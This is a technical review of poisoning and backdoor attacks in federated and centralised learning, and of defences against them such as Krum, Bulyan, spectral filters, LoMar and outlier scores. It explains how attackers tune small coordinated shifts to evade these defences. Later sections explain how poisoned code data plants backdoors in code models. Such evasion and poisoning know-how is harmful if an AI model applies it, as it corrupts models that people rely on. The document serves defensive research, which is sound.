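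El Mhamdi and colleagues tested the attack on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with 27 attackers among 57 participants. The attack lasted only the first 50 of 1,000 rounds, yet the model trained with Krum had not recovered by the end. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs of ten kinds of object, 18 attackers among 39 participants reduced Krum's accuracy by 33%. Both shares of attackers are close to the largest that Krum allows. With 9 attackers among 39 participants, Krum still failed on MNIST at a high learning rate (the size of each training step). At a fifth of that rate, Krum withstood the attack, but the model learned more slowly.

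One rule did better in the main tests. It finds the n − f updates that lie closest together and averages them, which requires comparing every subset of that size. The experiment used 11 participants, but El Mhamdi and colleagues estimate that a single round with 57 participants, 27 of them attackers, would take more than five months.

### Bulyan

Bulyan is a practical defense that combines Krum with a check on each coordinate. First the server runs Krum repeatedly, each time moving the update it chooses to a selection set, until the set contains n − 2f updates. Then, for each coordinate, the server finds the median of the selected values and averages the n − 4f values closest to it.

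With 39 participants and 9 attackers, the selection set has 21 updates, and for each coordinate the server averages the 3 values closest to the median. Even if all 9 attackers get into the set, they are a minority, so the median lies within the range of honest values. A value 1,000 standard deviations away no longer helps the attacker, because 3 other values will be closer to the median.

El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that, in any coordinate, Bulyan's output differs from an honest participant's value on average by at most a constant times s/√d, where s is the typical deviation of a whole honest update. In the million-parameter example, s and √d are both 1,000, so the bound is a small multiple of one standard deviation, compared with the earlier margin of about 1,000 standard deviations.

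In experiments with 9 attackers among 39 participants, Bulyan was as accurate as an average of the honest updates alone. But it tolerates fewer attackers, since it needs at least 4f + 3 participants to withstand f attackers, so attackers must make up less than a quarter of the participants. It also discards most of the honest information, and without any attack it learned more slowly than plain averaging when participants used small batches of data. The gap became small at about 24 images per batch on MNIST and 36 on CIFAR-10.

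### "A Little Is Enough"

Bulyan solves the problem if a deviation of about one standard deviation per coordinate is harmless. According to *A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019), earlier work on both attacks and defences had assumed that it is, because an attacker was thought to need large changes to at least some parameters. Baruch and colleagues showed that an attacker can also succeed by making small changes to many parameters.

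Krum cannot prevent this, as the distance calculation shows. If an attacker starts from the honest mean and moves every coordinate by z standard deviations, its squared distance from an honest update is about d + z²d. For z = 1 that is 2d, the same as between two honest updates. The attacker moves the same total distance from the mean as before, but does so through a million shifts of one standard deviation instead of a single shift of 1,000.

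Checking each coordinate separately doesn't help much either, because honest participants' values vary. Suppose 10 of 51 participants are malicious and all send a value one standard deviation above the mean. If honest values follow a normal curve, about 16% of the 41 honest participants, six or seven, send higher values, and about as many send values at least one standard deviation below the mean. A rule that removes the most extreme values removes these honest participants first, so the attackers make up a larger share of those who remain.

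The next table compares a rough calculation of this effect with the experiment on CIFAR-10, in which 20% of the participants were malicious and shifted every parameter by one standard deviation. The trimmed mean here is Bulyan's version, which averages the values closest to the median. The calculation for Bulyan assumes that all ten attackers pass its first stage.

| Rule | Calculated shift, in standard deviations | Accuracy lost on CIFAR-10 |
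|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.20 | 28% |
| Trimmed mean | 0.50 | 45% |
| Bulyan | 0.83 | 52% |
| Krum | 1.00 | 66% |

The accuracy losses must be relative, since the model reached only 59.6% without an attack. Plain averaging did best because it dilutes the attackers' updates with everyone else's, while Krum did worst because it applies a single update. Baruch and colleagues still advise against plain averaging because cruder attacks defeat it.

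In a separate experiment, Baruch and colleagues measured how much harm small shifts can do. They shifted every participant's updates, with no defence in place, and recorded the best accuracy the model reached.

| Shift in every parameter | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.1% | 59.6% |
| 0.5 standard deviations | 89.0% | 28.4% |
| 1 standard deviation | 82.4% | 20.9% |
| 1.5 standard deviations | 77.8% | 17.5% |

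A shift of one standard deviation reduced the CIFAR-10 model's accuracy by about 65%, almost exactly the drop seen with Krum under attack. This suggests that Krum selected a malicious update in nearly every round. Even when only 5% of participants were malicious, accuracy with Krum fell by 33%.

The variance among honest participants therefore determines how much harm an attacker can do while staying within the normal range. Baruch and colleagues use this to explain why the attack did less damage on MNIST. The task is easy, so honest participants soon agree on the right direction, and attackers have little room to deviate from it. On the harder task honest participants disagree more, so one standard deviation is a larger change. A handful of attackers with data from the same pool can exploit this without seeing anyone else's updates, because they can estimate the mean and standard deviation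 from their own.

The same approach works for backdoors, with even smaller shifts. In one test, 12 of 51 participants were malicious and tried to make the model misclassify any picture with a bright square in the corner. They limited their shift to 0.2 times the honest standard deviation (z = 0.2). On MNIST, the backdoor worked on at least 99.9% of marked pictures under the trimmed mean, Krum and Bulyan, while accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by less than one percentage point. On CIFAR-10, it worked on 81% to 95% of marked pictures, and ordinary accuracy fell by 4 to 8 points. Plain averaging again did better, with the backdoor working on 37% of marked pictures on MNIST and 7% on CIFAR-10, though a stronger version of the attack succeeded every time against it on MNIST.

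The experiments by Baruch and colleagues support the claim that the attack defeats rules based on the distance between updates or on extreme values in single coordinates, but not their broader claim that it goes undetected by all existing defences. All the malicious participants sent the same vector, so a search for duplicates would have found them. Their shared shift also adds variance to the round in one direction, which a spectral filter can measure. The paper refutes the assumption that a harmful update must be far from the honest ones. The parsimony argument therefore holds only in a weaker form, that attackers leave some signature but not necessarily a large deviation.

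### How distance-based rules perform now

These papers each tested a few attacks, mostly on small networks. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, compared 15 attacks and 17 defences on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They varied whether participants held similar or dissimilar data, and whether they took one training step per round or several. The table gives averages over all these conditions. Model poisoning here means that attackers craft the updates themselves, and data poisoning includes some attacks that also manipulate the training. The model poisoning figures are the final model's accuracy (higher is better), and the data poisoning figures are the attack's success rate (lower is better).

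| Rule | Model poisoning: accuracy, MNIST | Model poisoning: accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Data poisoning: attack success, MNIST | Data poisoning: attack success, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 62.4% | 57.2% | 76.7% | 57.9% |
| Krum | 58.4% | 60.2% | 29.1% | 9.0% |
| Multi-Krum | 57.2% | 64.6% | 32.5% | 8.6% |
| Bulyan | 56.4% | 63.0% | 27.8% | 11.3% |
| Median | 72.5% | 68.8% | 42.4% | 54.5% |
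| FLTrust | 92.0% | 72.0% | 18.8% | 46.3% |

Against model poisoning, Krum and its relatives are hardly better than no defence on average, and on MNIST they are slightly worse. The median of each coordinate beats all three on both datasets. FLTrust does best, but it relies on clean data held by the server, which the other rules don't have.

Much of the weakness comes from dissimilar data, which violates Krum's assumption. On CIFAR-10 with one training step per round, Krum reached 65.8% accuracy when participants held similar data, compared with 57.4% for the plain average. With dissimilar data, Krum fell to 43.9% and the plain average to 51.1%. *SpectralKrum* (2025) reports an even lower average accuracy for Krum, 26% to 28% across attacks, and also attributes it to the violated assumption. That paper proposes a rival to Krum, so the independent benchmark figures above are better evidence.

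With dissimilar data on CIFAR-10, taking several training steps per round raised Multi-Krum from 46.0% to 71.5% and Bulyan from 43.3% to 71.4%. Krum rose only to 57.5%, about level with the plain average. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the extra steps smooth out small deviations and amplify large ones, which makes malicious updates easier to tell apart from honest ones.

The number of attackers also affects Krum's accuracy, which dropped by about 35% on MNIST as their share rose from 10% to 48%. Krum's guarantee requires n > 2f + 2, so it doesn't apply at 48%, where 24 of the 50 participants are attackers.

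The benchmark also qualifies the result of Baruch and colleagues. Averaged over the defences, their attack reduced accuracy on MNIST from 95.1% to 57.6%, but on CIFAR-10 only from 71.2% to 70.1%. In the original experiments, the attack did more damage on CIFAR-10. Zhang and colleagues attribute the weak result to the formula that sets the size of the shift, which gave values too small to do harm. Baruch and colleagues had chosen a shift of one standard deviation for their own CIFAR-10 experiment. Small deviations can be enough, but an attacker has to tune them to the task. Cruder attacks that need no such tuning did more damage on CIFAR-10. Sending random noise reduced average accuracy to 50.3%, and reversing the sign of the update reduced it to 54.2%.

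Distance-based rules do far better against data poisoning. Krum, Multi-Krum and Bulyan cut the attacks' average success rate on CIFAR-10 from 58% to around 10%, and Zhang and colleagues recommend Krum and Multi-Krum. The rules probably work here because most of these attackers don't adjust their updates to stay close to the honest ones. An attacker who only corrupts training data has to send whatever update results, and if that update is unusual, Krum probably won't select it. This fits Avent and colleagues' suspicion that the Byzantine assumption is too strong for data poisoning. The protection is weaker on MNIST, where the attacks still succeeded 29% of the time against Krum, and up to 46% when participants held dissimilar data.

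## Excess variance: the case in which the principle is a theorem

Krum can miss attackers whose updates are a normal distance from honest ones and all push the same way. But a shared push spreads the round's updates along its direction, and the server can measure that spread by calculating the variance from the updates alone. The variance that a minority adds is exactly related to how far it moves the average. For attacks that work by moving the average, it is therefore a theorem that an effective attack leaves a measurable difference.

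### Derivation of the bound

Along any one direction, each update reduces to a single number. Let ε be the fraction of updates that are poisoned, a the average of the clean numbers and b the average of the poisoned ones. The overall average is (1 − ε)a + εb, so the attackers have moved it away from a by

Δ = ε(b − a)

The variance of the whole round consists of the variance within each group and a term for the gap between the groups:

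total variance = (1 − ε) × clean variance + ε × poisoned variance + ε(1 − ε)(b − a)²

The first two terms can't be negative. Replacing b − a with Δ/ε in the last term gives

total variance ≥ (1 − ε)Δ²/ε

This holds along every direction. If λ is the largest variance along any direction, the attackers can't have moved the average in any direction by more than

Δ ≤ √(ελ / (1 − ε))

The server can find λ without trying every direction. It computes the covariance matrix, which records how each pair of coordinates varies together. The matrix's top eigenvalue is λ, and its top eigenvector is the direction of largest variance.

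Diakonikolas and Kane (2019), in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*, base their survey of robust mean estimation on the same decomposition. Their adversary can inspect all the points and replace a fraction ε of them with arbitrary ones. The derivation holds whatever the attackers know and however closely they collude, because it is only arithmetic about two groups of numbers.

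### Why the server must know the honest variance

The bound is useful only if λ is small when nobody attacks. A server that observes λ = 9 and expects at most 10% of participants to be malicious can conclude that they moved the average by at most 1, but not that anyone attacked, because honest participants with very different data could produce the same variance. To recognise an excess, the server needs to know an upper limit on the variance of clean updates.

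In the earlier example of 100 participants, 10 of them malicious, the variance within each group is 1. The table shows how the total variance changes as the gap between the groups grows.

| Gap between groups | Actual shift of the average | Total variance | Largest shift the variance allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.09 | 0.35 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 3.25 | 0.60 |

The variance of 100 normally distributed values has a sampling error of about 0.14. A total of 3.25 exceeds the expected value of 1 by about 16 times that error, so the server can be practically certain that something is wrong. A total of 1.09 is well within the error, so the server can't detect the attack, but it knows that any attack shifted the average by no more than 0.35.

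If the server also knows that the clean variance is at least 1, it knows that honest participants contribute at least 0.9 to the total. Subtracting this amount tightens the limits to 0.15 and 0.51, close to the actual shifts of 0.1 and 0.5.

The ten attackers can avoid even the small increase to 1.09 by all sending the same value. The variance within their group is then zero, and a gap of 1 gives a total variance of 0.99, slightly less than without an attack.

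### A limit on harm that doesn't identify the attackers

The theorem limits the harm that an undetected attack can do. It does not identify the attackers, and in some rounds nobody could, as in the earlier case where 39 participants send 0 and 12 send 1. The bound can be exact in such rounds. If 90 participants send 0 and 10 send 3.33, the variance is 1, which is normal, and the correct average is 0.33 if the ten are honest and 0 if they are malicious. This difference of 0.33 is the largest shift that the theorem allows.

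According to Diakonikolas and Kane, a server that has only an upper bound σ² on the variance of honest updates can't guarantee an error much below σ√ε. If the honest updates are known to be normally distributed, the unavoidable error is smaller, roughly proportional to ε, because a normal distribution has few values far from its mean for attackers to imitate.

Diakonikolas and Kane also explain why the server shouldn't judge updates one at a time. Attackers who stay within the √d margin that defeats Krum, which is 1,000 standard deviations for a million parameters, look ordinary individually. If each deviates in its own random direction, their effects largely cancel, and the server can leave them in. If a tenth of the participants deviate by 1,000 in the same direction, they move the average by 100, but they also add 90,000 to the variance in that direction, which should be 1. The server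 therefore only has to find the attackers who deviate together, whom Diakonikolas and Kane call a "conspiracy".

### How filtering removes updates

Once the variance is too high, the server has to decide which updates to remove. Diakonikolas and five co-authors introduced an algorithm for this in *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability* (2016). The version in *Robust Generalized Method of Moments* (2021) is short:

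1. Calculate the mean, the covariance matrix and its top eigenvector v.
2. Score each update by its squared distance from the mean along v.
3. If the average score, which equals the variance along v, is below a set limit, stop and keep the remaining updates.
4. Otherwise, pick a random number between zero and the highest score, and remove every update that scores above it.
5. Start again with the remaining updates.

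Each update's chance of removal is its score divided by the highest score, so the expected number of removals from each group is proportional to the group's total score. With a gap of 5, the ten attackers score about 212 in total and the 90 honest participants about 112, so the filter removes nearly two attackers for each honest participant on average. If the highest score is about 36, the first pass removes about six attackers and three honest participants.

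With a gap of 1, the totals are about 18 for the attackers and 91 for the honest participants, so the same procedure would remove about five honest participants for each attacker. The filter must therefore stop while the variance is still somewhat above normal. *Robust Generalized Method of Moments* proves that, with a suitable limit, each filtering step removes at least as many poisoned points as clean ones in expectation.

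The proofs use high limits. *Communication-efficient distributed eigenspace estimation with arbitrary node failures* (2022) sets the limit at 18 times the assumed clean variance, and *A Unified Approach to Robust Mean Estimation* (2019) sets it at 32 times. In the 100-participant example, the attackers would need a gap of about 14 to exceed the lower limit and about 19 to exceed the higher one. In the round with a gap of 5, both filters would stop immediately, even though the excess variance is obvious. A server can use a lower limit, but then the proof no longer applies.

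*Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* (2017) gives a template for filters that can use more knowledge about how honest data is distributed. If honest values rarely lie far from the mean, the filter looks for a distance beyond which the round contains more updates than expected from honest data, and removes the updates beyond that distance.

All these filters need the clean variance as an input, but the adaptive filter in *Communication-efficient distributed eigenspace estimation with arbitrary node failures* can use a range supplied in advance instead of an exact value. It starts with the largest value in the range and repeatedly halves it, computing an estimate each time. If a new estimate differs from any earlier one by more than the error limits of the two estimates allow, the latest value must have been too small, and the filter returns the estimate from the step before.

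### More parameters than participants

Filtering was an advance because its error does not grow with the number of parameters. Diakonikolas and Kane point out that the error does grow if one takes the median of each coordinate. In the 100-participant example, ten attackers could shift the median by about 0.14 standard deviations. If they do this in each of a million coordinates, the total displacement is 140. With enough participants, a filter would keep it to about one or two, even by the loose bounds in the proofs.

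However, if the server has only an upper bound on the clean variance, the guarantee requires a number of participants roughly proportional to d/ε, where d is the number of parameters and ε is the fraction of attackers. With a million parameters and 10% attackers, each round would need on the order of ten million participants.

With only 100 participants, the sample covariance matrix is a poor estimate of the true covariance, even without an attack. Suppose honest updates vary independently in each of a million coordinates, with a variance of 1. Their total variance is about a million. But 100 points can vary around their mean along at most 99 directions, so the variance along each of these is about 10,000. The theorem still holds, but with λ = 10,000 its bound on how far the attackers can shift the average is 33 instead of 0.33.

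Some attacks stand out even against this background. When ten colluders send the same vector, one standard deviation from the honest mean in every coordinate, the variance along the direction of their shift is about 91,000. The variance is the same if they instead shift a single coordinate by 1,000. Both attacks defeat Krum, but a spectral test, which uses eigenvalues, easily detects them.

Smaller shifts produce less variance than honest noise. Baruch and colleagues planted a backdoor with a shift of 0.2 standard deviations in every coordinate. In this example, ten colluders using that shift would produce a variance below 5,000 along their direction, about half of what honest noise produces along each of its own directions. The top eigenvector would then point along honest noise, so a filter would remove honest participants.

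In *Manipulating the Byzantine*, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2021) proposed Divide-and-Conquer, a spectral defence for federated learning. They first designed poisoning attacks that reduced model accuracy 1.5 to 60 times as much as earlier ones did. They then found Divide-and-Conquer 2.5 to 12 times more resilient than existing robust aggregation rules, depending on the dataset and model.

These results suggest that a spectral test can be useful on real updates, with far fewer participants than the proofs require. However, the ratios compare Divide-and-Conquer with defences that the new attacks had shown to be weak, so even a large ratio doesn't guarantee an accurate model. The same researchers designed both the attacks and the defence, so an independent comparison would be stronger evidence.

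### Spectral signatures of backdoors

The same mathematics can expose poisoned training examples if the trainer has all the data. In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) studied an attacker who adds images with a small mark and a false label, such as marked planes labelled "bird". The images labelled "bird" then consist of a large clean group and a small poisoned one, like the updates in a round.

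Tran and colleagues define when a spectral test can tell the groups apart. Let v again be the top eigenvector of the combined set. The groups are ε-spectrally separable if there is a distance t such that, measured along v from the overall mean:

- fewer than a fraction ε of the clean points lie further away than t
- fewer than a fraction ε of the poisoned points lie closer than t

For ε = 10%, a test that flags everything beyond t would catch more than 90% of the poisoned images and flag fewer than 10% of the clean ones. Tran and colleagues prove that such a t exists whenever the squared distance between the two group means is at least 6σ²/ε, where σ² limits the variance within each group. With σ = 1 and ε = 10%, this guarantee of identification requires the means to be at least 7.7 apart, whereas a gap of 5 was enough to detect an attack among 100 participants.

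Raw images don't meet this standard, because pictures of birds differ so much from one another that a few changed pixels make no visible difference to the variance. Tran and colleagues instead use the network's learned representation of each image, which is the list of numbers that a late layer computes from the image. Learning the backdoor should lead the network to amplify the mark, because the mark alone predicts the label. Simpler statistics still fail on these representations. The lengths of the clean and poisoned vectors overlap substantially, and projecting the vectors onto a random direction doesn't separate them either.

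The defence trains a network on the suspect data, scores each class's images along the top eigenvector, removes the highest-scoring ones and retrains from scratch. It needs an upper limit on the number of poisoned images and removes 1.5 times that number from every class. The next table shows some results on CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training images per class. Backdoor success is the share of marked test images that the network assigned to the attacker's class.

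| Attacker's class | Poisoned images added | Success before removal | Poisoned images left | Success after removal | Success with clean training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird | 250 | 74.2% | 57 | 2.0% | 1.2% |
| Bird | 500 | 89.8% | 7 | 1.5% | 1.2% |
| Cat | 250 | 83.3% | 24 | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Cat | 500 | 92.0% | 0 | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Horse | 250 | 99.8% | 0 | 1.0% | 0.8% |
| Horse | 500 | 99.8% | 0 | 1.2% | 0.8% |

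The defence works very well against these attacks, and accuracy on ordinary images stayed between 92% and 93%. But its success doesn't depend on identifying the poisoned images accurately. With 250 poisoned images, it removes 375 images from each of the ten classes, or 3,750 altogether, so at least 93% of the removed images are clean. This does little harm when a class has thousands of similar pictures, but it would do much more if a server excluded hospitals this way.

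Tran and colleagues' measurements also let us check the variance bound on real data. In the plane-to-bird attack, adding the poisoned images moved the mean representation by 6.19. If 500 of the 5,500 images were poisoned, as in the paper's plots, ε is 1/11 and the variance must be at least 384. The reported singular value of about 1,613 corresponds to a variance of about 473, compared with 285 for the clean birds. So the bound holds, and the gap between the clean and poisoned images can account for most of the variance along the top direction.

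From the same figures, the squared distance between the group means is about 4,600, while guaranteed separation requires about 18,800. The defence therefore works far outside the range that the proof covers, probably because the proof allows for distributions much less favourable than those of the actual representations.

The method still worked when the clean images differed moderately from one another. Tran and colleagues merged cats and dogs into a single class of pets, which increased the clean variance, and added marked cars labelled "pet". The defence removed every poisoned image in all eight runs.

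A federated server couldn't use the method in this form because it never receives the training images. Tran and colleagues also tried robust statistical methods that other researchers had developed for the optimisation process to prevent a loss of accuracy. Those methods did not reliably detect the poisoned images.

### Backdoors that the spectral test misses

The separation in these experiments depends on how the attacker makes the poisoned images. Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash (2020), in *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks*, made poisoned images with correct labels and no visible mark. The attacker slightly changes the pixels of a picture from the target class until the network represents it much like a marked picture from another class. A model trained on such images responds to the mark even though the mark never appears in the training images.

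They tested the attack on ten pairs of ImageNet classes, using a pretrained network and retraining only its last layer. Accuracy on marked images fell from 98.7% to 43.7%, while accuracy on ordinary images stayed at 98.2%. They then applied the spectral defence to each target class, which contained 800 clean images and 100 poisoned ones, and removed the 135 images with the highest scores. In eight of the ten pairs, all 135 were clean. In the other two, 55 and 8 of the removed images were poisoned.

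Picking 135 images at random would have caught about 15 of the 100 poisoned images on average. In most pairs, then, the poisoned images lay closer to the mean along the top eigenvector than many clean images did, so the test tended to pick clean images instead. Saha and colleagues had even specified the poisoned class for the defence, information a real defender would not have.

This doesn't contradict the theorem, which concerns only how far poisoned points move a mean. A classifier doesn't average its training images, so an attacker can shift the boundary between two classes without moving the mean of either very far. Tran and colleagues also expect the network to learn to amplify the mark in its representations, which it couldn't do here because only the last layer was retrained.

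Updates in federated learning are different because, under plain averaging, attackers influence the model only through the mean of the updates. The theorem therefore limits how far they can move the model in a round, but a small movement may be enough to plant a backdoor. There is also a proof that, without assumptions about the data or the attack, a backdoor can be indistinguishable from a natural feature.

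Attacks without a trigger are also hard for spectral tests to detect. Improta (2025), in *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators*, poisoned 5% to 20% of the training examples for three models by replacing secure code with insecure code that does the same job, leaving the task descriptions unchanged. The spectral test did best on CodeT5+ with 20% of the examples poisoned, where it found a quarter of the poisoned examples and half of the examples it flagged were poisoned. On an older model, CodeBERT, only 3% of the flagged examples were poisoned, compared with the 20% expected from random flagging.

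Semgrep, a program that searches code for known insecure patterns, did much better. At 20% poisoning, it found 62% of the poisoned examples, and 80% of the examples it flagged were poisoned. The poisoned code differed measurably from the clean code, but the models' representations mostly failed to capture the difference. The training set had only about 1,200 examples, so the exact figures may not carry over to larger sets.

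Even when code does contain a trigger, the result depends on how the defender sets up the test. In *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*, Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2025) attacked models that summarize code. A trigger in the code made the model produce a fixed sentence describing the function as safe. The trigger was fixed, generated at random from a grammar, or adapted to the surrounding code. Without a defence, every version worked 100% of the time, even with 1% of the training data poisoned.

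The usual defence for code scores examples along the top ten eigenvectors and removes 1.5 times the expected number of poisoned examples. Le and colleagues compared it with 28 combinations of settings and found a better combination in five of nine scenarios. At 1% poisoning, both the usual and the best settings stopped all three attacks. The table gives the backdoor's success rate after the defence at higher poisoning rates.

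| Trigger | Share poisoned | Usual settings | Best settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 5% | 98.3% | 28.1% |
| Fixed | 10% | 100% | 42.1% |
| Random | 5% | 100% | 4.3% |
| Random | 10% | 100% | 99.0% |
| Adaptive | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| Adaptive | 10% | 39.0% | 13.7% |

The best settings are hard to choose in practice. At 1% poisoning, attacks succeeded 98% of the time on average when the test used one to three eigenvectors, but only 11% of the time when it used ten or more. At 5% and 10%, using fewer eigenvectors was slightly better. The variance formula suggests why more were needed at 1%. For the same gap between the groups, 1% of poisoned examples add only about a ninth as much variance as 10% do, so the direction separating the groups may not be among the top few eigenvectors. A defender doesn't normally know the share of poisoned data, whereas Le and colleagues chose the best settings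 by measuring how well each attack still worked.

Removing nearly all the poisoned examples may not be enough either. With the fixed trigger at 5% and the best settings, only 0.17% of the remaining examples were poisoned, but the backdoor still worked 28% of the time.

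## Comparing an update with its neighbours: LoMar and FoolsGold

Krum and the spectral tests compare an update with all or nearly all of the others in the round. A server can instead compare it with only the few updates closest to it. LoMar and the local outlier factor treat an update as suspicious when these neighbours are too far away, whereas FoolsGold does so when a neighbour is too near. Which approach works depends on how similar honest participants are to one another.

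### How LoMar scores an update

Li and colleagues accept the parsimony argument, but think earlier defences failed because they treated malicious updates only as global anomalies. Updates have so many parameters that a precise global criterion is hard to find. An attacker who relabels 1s as 7s needs to alter only a few of those parameters, so the malicious updates can lie close to clean ones.

LoMar therefore compares each update with its own neighbourhood:

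1. The server finds the update's k nearest neighbours by Euclidean distance. It doesn't know how many attackers there are, so k may be as large as 40% of the participants, the largest share of attackers that Li and colleagues consider.
2. It splits the update into parts that belong to the model's different output labels, such as the ten digits.
3. For each part, it estimates how densely the neighbours surround the update. Each neighbour contributes a value K (the kernel), which is large for a close neighbour and shrinks with distance, and the density q is the average of these k values. A constant h, the bandwidth, determines how fast K shrinks.
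4. It divides the average density around the neighbours by the density around the update itself.
5. It multiplies the ratios for all the labels. The product is the malicious factor, F.

For a single label, this gives

F = (average q of the neighbours) / (q of the update)

In the earlier example, honest participants sent −1, 0, 1, 9, 10 and 11 and an attacker sent 5. With k = 2 and h = 1, the attacker's density is 0.14 (leaving out a constant that cancels in the ratio), and its neighbours 1 and 9 each have a density of 0.49. The attacker's factor is therefore 3.6, while the honest participants' factors are between 0.8 and 1.1.

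### What LoMar's theorems cover

The server still needs a threshold ε for F. Li and colleagues prove that, under idealised conditions with infinitely many participants spread evenly around an update, a clean update has an expected score of 1. They also bound the probability of a false alarm, which is the chance that a clean update scores above a threshold ε:

P(F > ε) ≤ exp(−4π(ε − 1)²(k + 1)²h / (k(2k + ε + 1)²V²))

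Here V is the volume of the neighbourhood. The bound improves as the threshold ε rises above 1, but LoMar never uses a threshold above 1. At ε = 1 the exponent is zero, so the bound on the probability is 1, which is true of any probability. The proof doesn't cover lower thresholds, so the theorem gives no guarantee for LoMar at the thresholds Li and colleagues use.

The formula also contradicts the algorithm. It gives an isolated update a high score, but the algorithm keeps only the updates that score at least ε. With ε = 1, it would keep the attacker at 5 and discard the honest updates 0 and 10. Li and colleagues found that thresholds above 1 lowered overall accuracy, probably because the server removed more clean updates. This result fits the algorithm but not the formula, so they probably computed the inverse of the printed score.

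If the rule were reversed and the server discarded every update that scores above 1, it would remove the attacker, but also the honest updates −1, 1, 9 and 11, which score 1.1. Honest scores vary around 1, so the threshold needs some margin.

### Results against global rules

Li and colleagues tested LoMar on handwritten digits (MNIST), network intrusion records (KDDCup99), product reviews (Amazon) and photographs of faces (VGGFace2). In the main experiments, the attackers mislabelled one class as another. The MNIST experiment had 1,000 honest participants and 100 malicious ones, and the Amazon experiment had 50 and 5. Honest participants each drew their examples at random from the whole dataset, so their data were similar. The table gives accuracy on the class under attack and on the classes not involved in the attack.

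| Defence | MNIST, attacked class | MNIST, other classes | Amazon, attacked class | Amazon, other classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoMar | 97.7% | 93.0% | 98.8% | 98.9% |
| FoolsGold | 91.1% | 51.2% | 97.1% | 97.0% |
| FoolsGold and Krum | 99.6% | 88.0% | 96.0% | 91.7% |
| Krum | 5.1% | 81.5% | 8.4% | 91.5% |
| Median | 92.5% | 61.0% | 95.9% | 50.0% |
| None | 7.8% | 92.5% | 1.5% | 99.8% |
| None, and no attack | 98.2% | 94.6% | 99.4% | 99.6% |

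LoMar restores accuracy on the attacked class almost completely and does little harm to the other classes. Combining FoolsGold with Krum does slightly better on the attacked digit but harms the other digits more. Results on the intrusion records were similar.

LoMar's lead was larger when attackers mislabelled four digits at once. Its overall accuracy was 88.5%, compared with 80.2% for FoolsGold, 73.4% for Krum and 70.5% without a defence. Combining FoolsGold and Krum gave an accuracy of 41.5%, and the resulting model never recognised an 8. LoMar did less well when attackers also enlarged their updates tenfold. With 40% malicious participants, its accuracy on the attacked digit fell to 63.3%, while that of the combined defence fell to 21.4%.

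These figures need independent confirmation. FoolsGold's 51.2% accuracy on eight of the ten digits would limit its overall accuracy on MNIST to about 61%, yet the paper reports 78.3%. The collapse without a defence is also hard to explain, because participants in the setup Li and colleagues describe held about ten correctly labelled examples of the attacked digit for every mislabelled one. That should have been enough to outweigh the attack under plain averaging.

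### The local outlier factor

Another way to compare densities is the local outlier factor, a standard score for finding anomalies that predates federated learning. Zhang, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Runtime Backdoor Detection for Federated Learning via Representational Dissimilarity Analysis*, used it to detect participants who plant backdoors. (They are not the group behind the benchmark of 15 attacks and 17 defences.)

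Their method compares how models behave rather than their parameters. The server keeps a small set of clean test data and feeds 100 examples from each class to every participant's model. For each pair of examples, it measures how differently the model responds to the two. These measurements form the model's representational dissimilarity matrix. The distance between two participants is 1 minus the correlation between their matrices.

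The server then computes the local outlier factor from these distances:

- The k-distance of a participant b is the distance from b to its k-th nearest neighbour.
- The reachability distance from a to b is the distance between them or b's k-distance, whichever is larger. This smooths out chance differences among participants who are close together.
- The density around a is 1 divided by its average reachability distance to its k nearest neighbours.
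- The local outlier factor of a is the average density around its neighbours divided by the density around a.

Honest participants score about 1 if they form a dense group, because each has about the same density as its neighbours. Zhang and colleagues show that if the largest reachability distance in the group is at most 1 + ε times the smallest, every score in the group lies between 1/(1 + ε) and 1 + ε. For example, if the largest distance is at most 20% greater than the smallest, honest scores lie between about 0.83 and 1.2.

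An attacker further out has a lower density than its honest neighbours and scores above 1. Its score is at least its own smallest reachability distance divided by the largest reachability distance among its neighbours. If these distances are 6 and 3, the attacker scores at least 2.

This reasoning works only if honest participants are in the majority and resemble one another more than they resemble attackers. The value of k must also be at least the number of attackers. Otherwise colluders can pass, just as the three who all sent 40 passed the nearest-neighbour test.

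### Why the server removes attackers in several passes

Attackers can also hide one another when they are not close together. Suppose seven honest participants lie at 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 on a line, and three attackers lie at 9, 13 and 20. Zhang and colleagues set k to half the number of participants still being examined and the threshold to 1.5.

| Position | Sender | Score in the first pass (k = 5) | Score in the second pass (k = 4) |
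|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 6 | honest | 0.95 to 1.02 | 0.91 to 1.24 |
| 9 | attacker | 1.30 | 1.67 |
| 13 | attacker | 1.92 | already removed |
| 20 | attacker | 2.80 | already removed |

The first pass removes the attackers at 13 and 20 but misses the one at 9. The attacker at 9 has the attacker at 13 among its five neighbours, and because the surroundings of 13 are sparse, 9 looks less unusual by comparison. The second pass removes it, because k has fallen to 4 and all its neighbours are now honest, which raises its score above the threshold. The third pass removes nobody, and the procedure stops.

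A threshold of 1.2 would have caught all three attackers in this example. On real models, honest scores vary more, so the server must choose between flagging honest participants and missing attackers. The problem gets worse when the share of attackers is larger or the honest participants' data is more varied.

For such cases, Zhang and colleagues let the server lower the threshold. After a first pass with the usual threshold, the server selects the remaining participants whose average distance from the others is above the mean, and uses their average score as the new threshold. Some participants are always above the mean, so the server takes this step only if the selected participants are further from the others than honest ones normally are. It learns what is normal from early rounds, which assumes that nobody attacks that early. Attackers have a reason to wait, since later averaging can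 undo an early backdoor, but the server can't make them wait.

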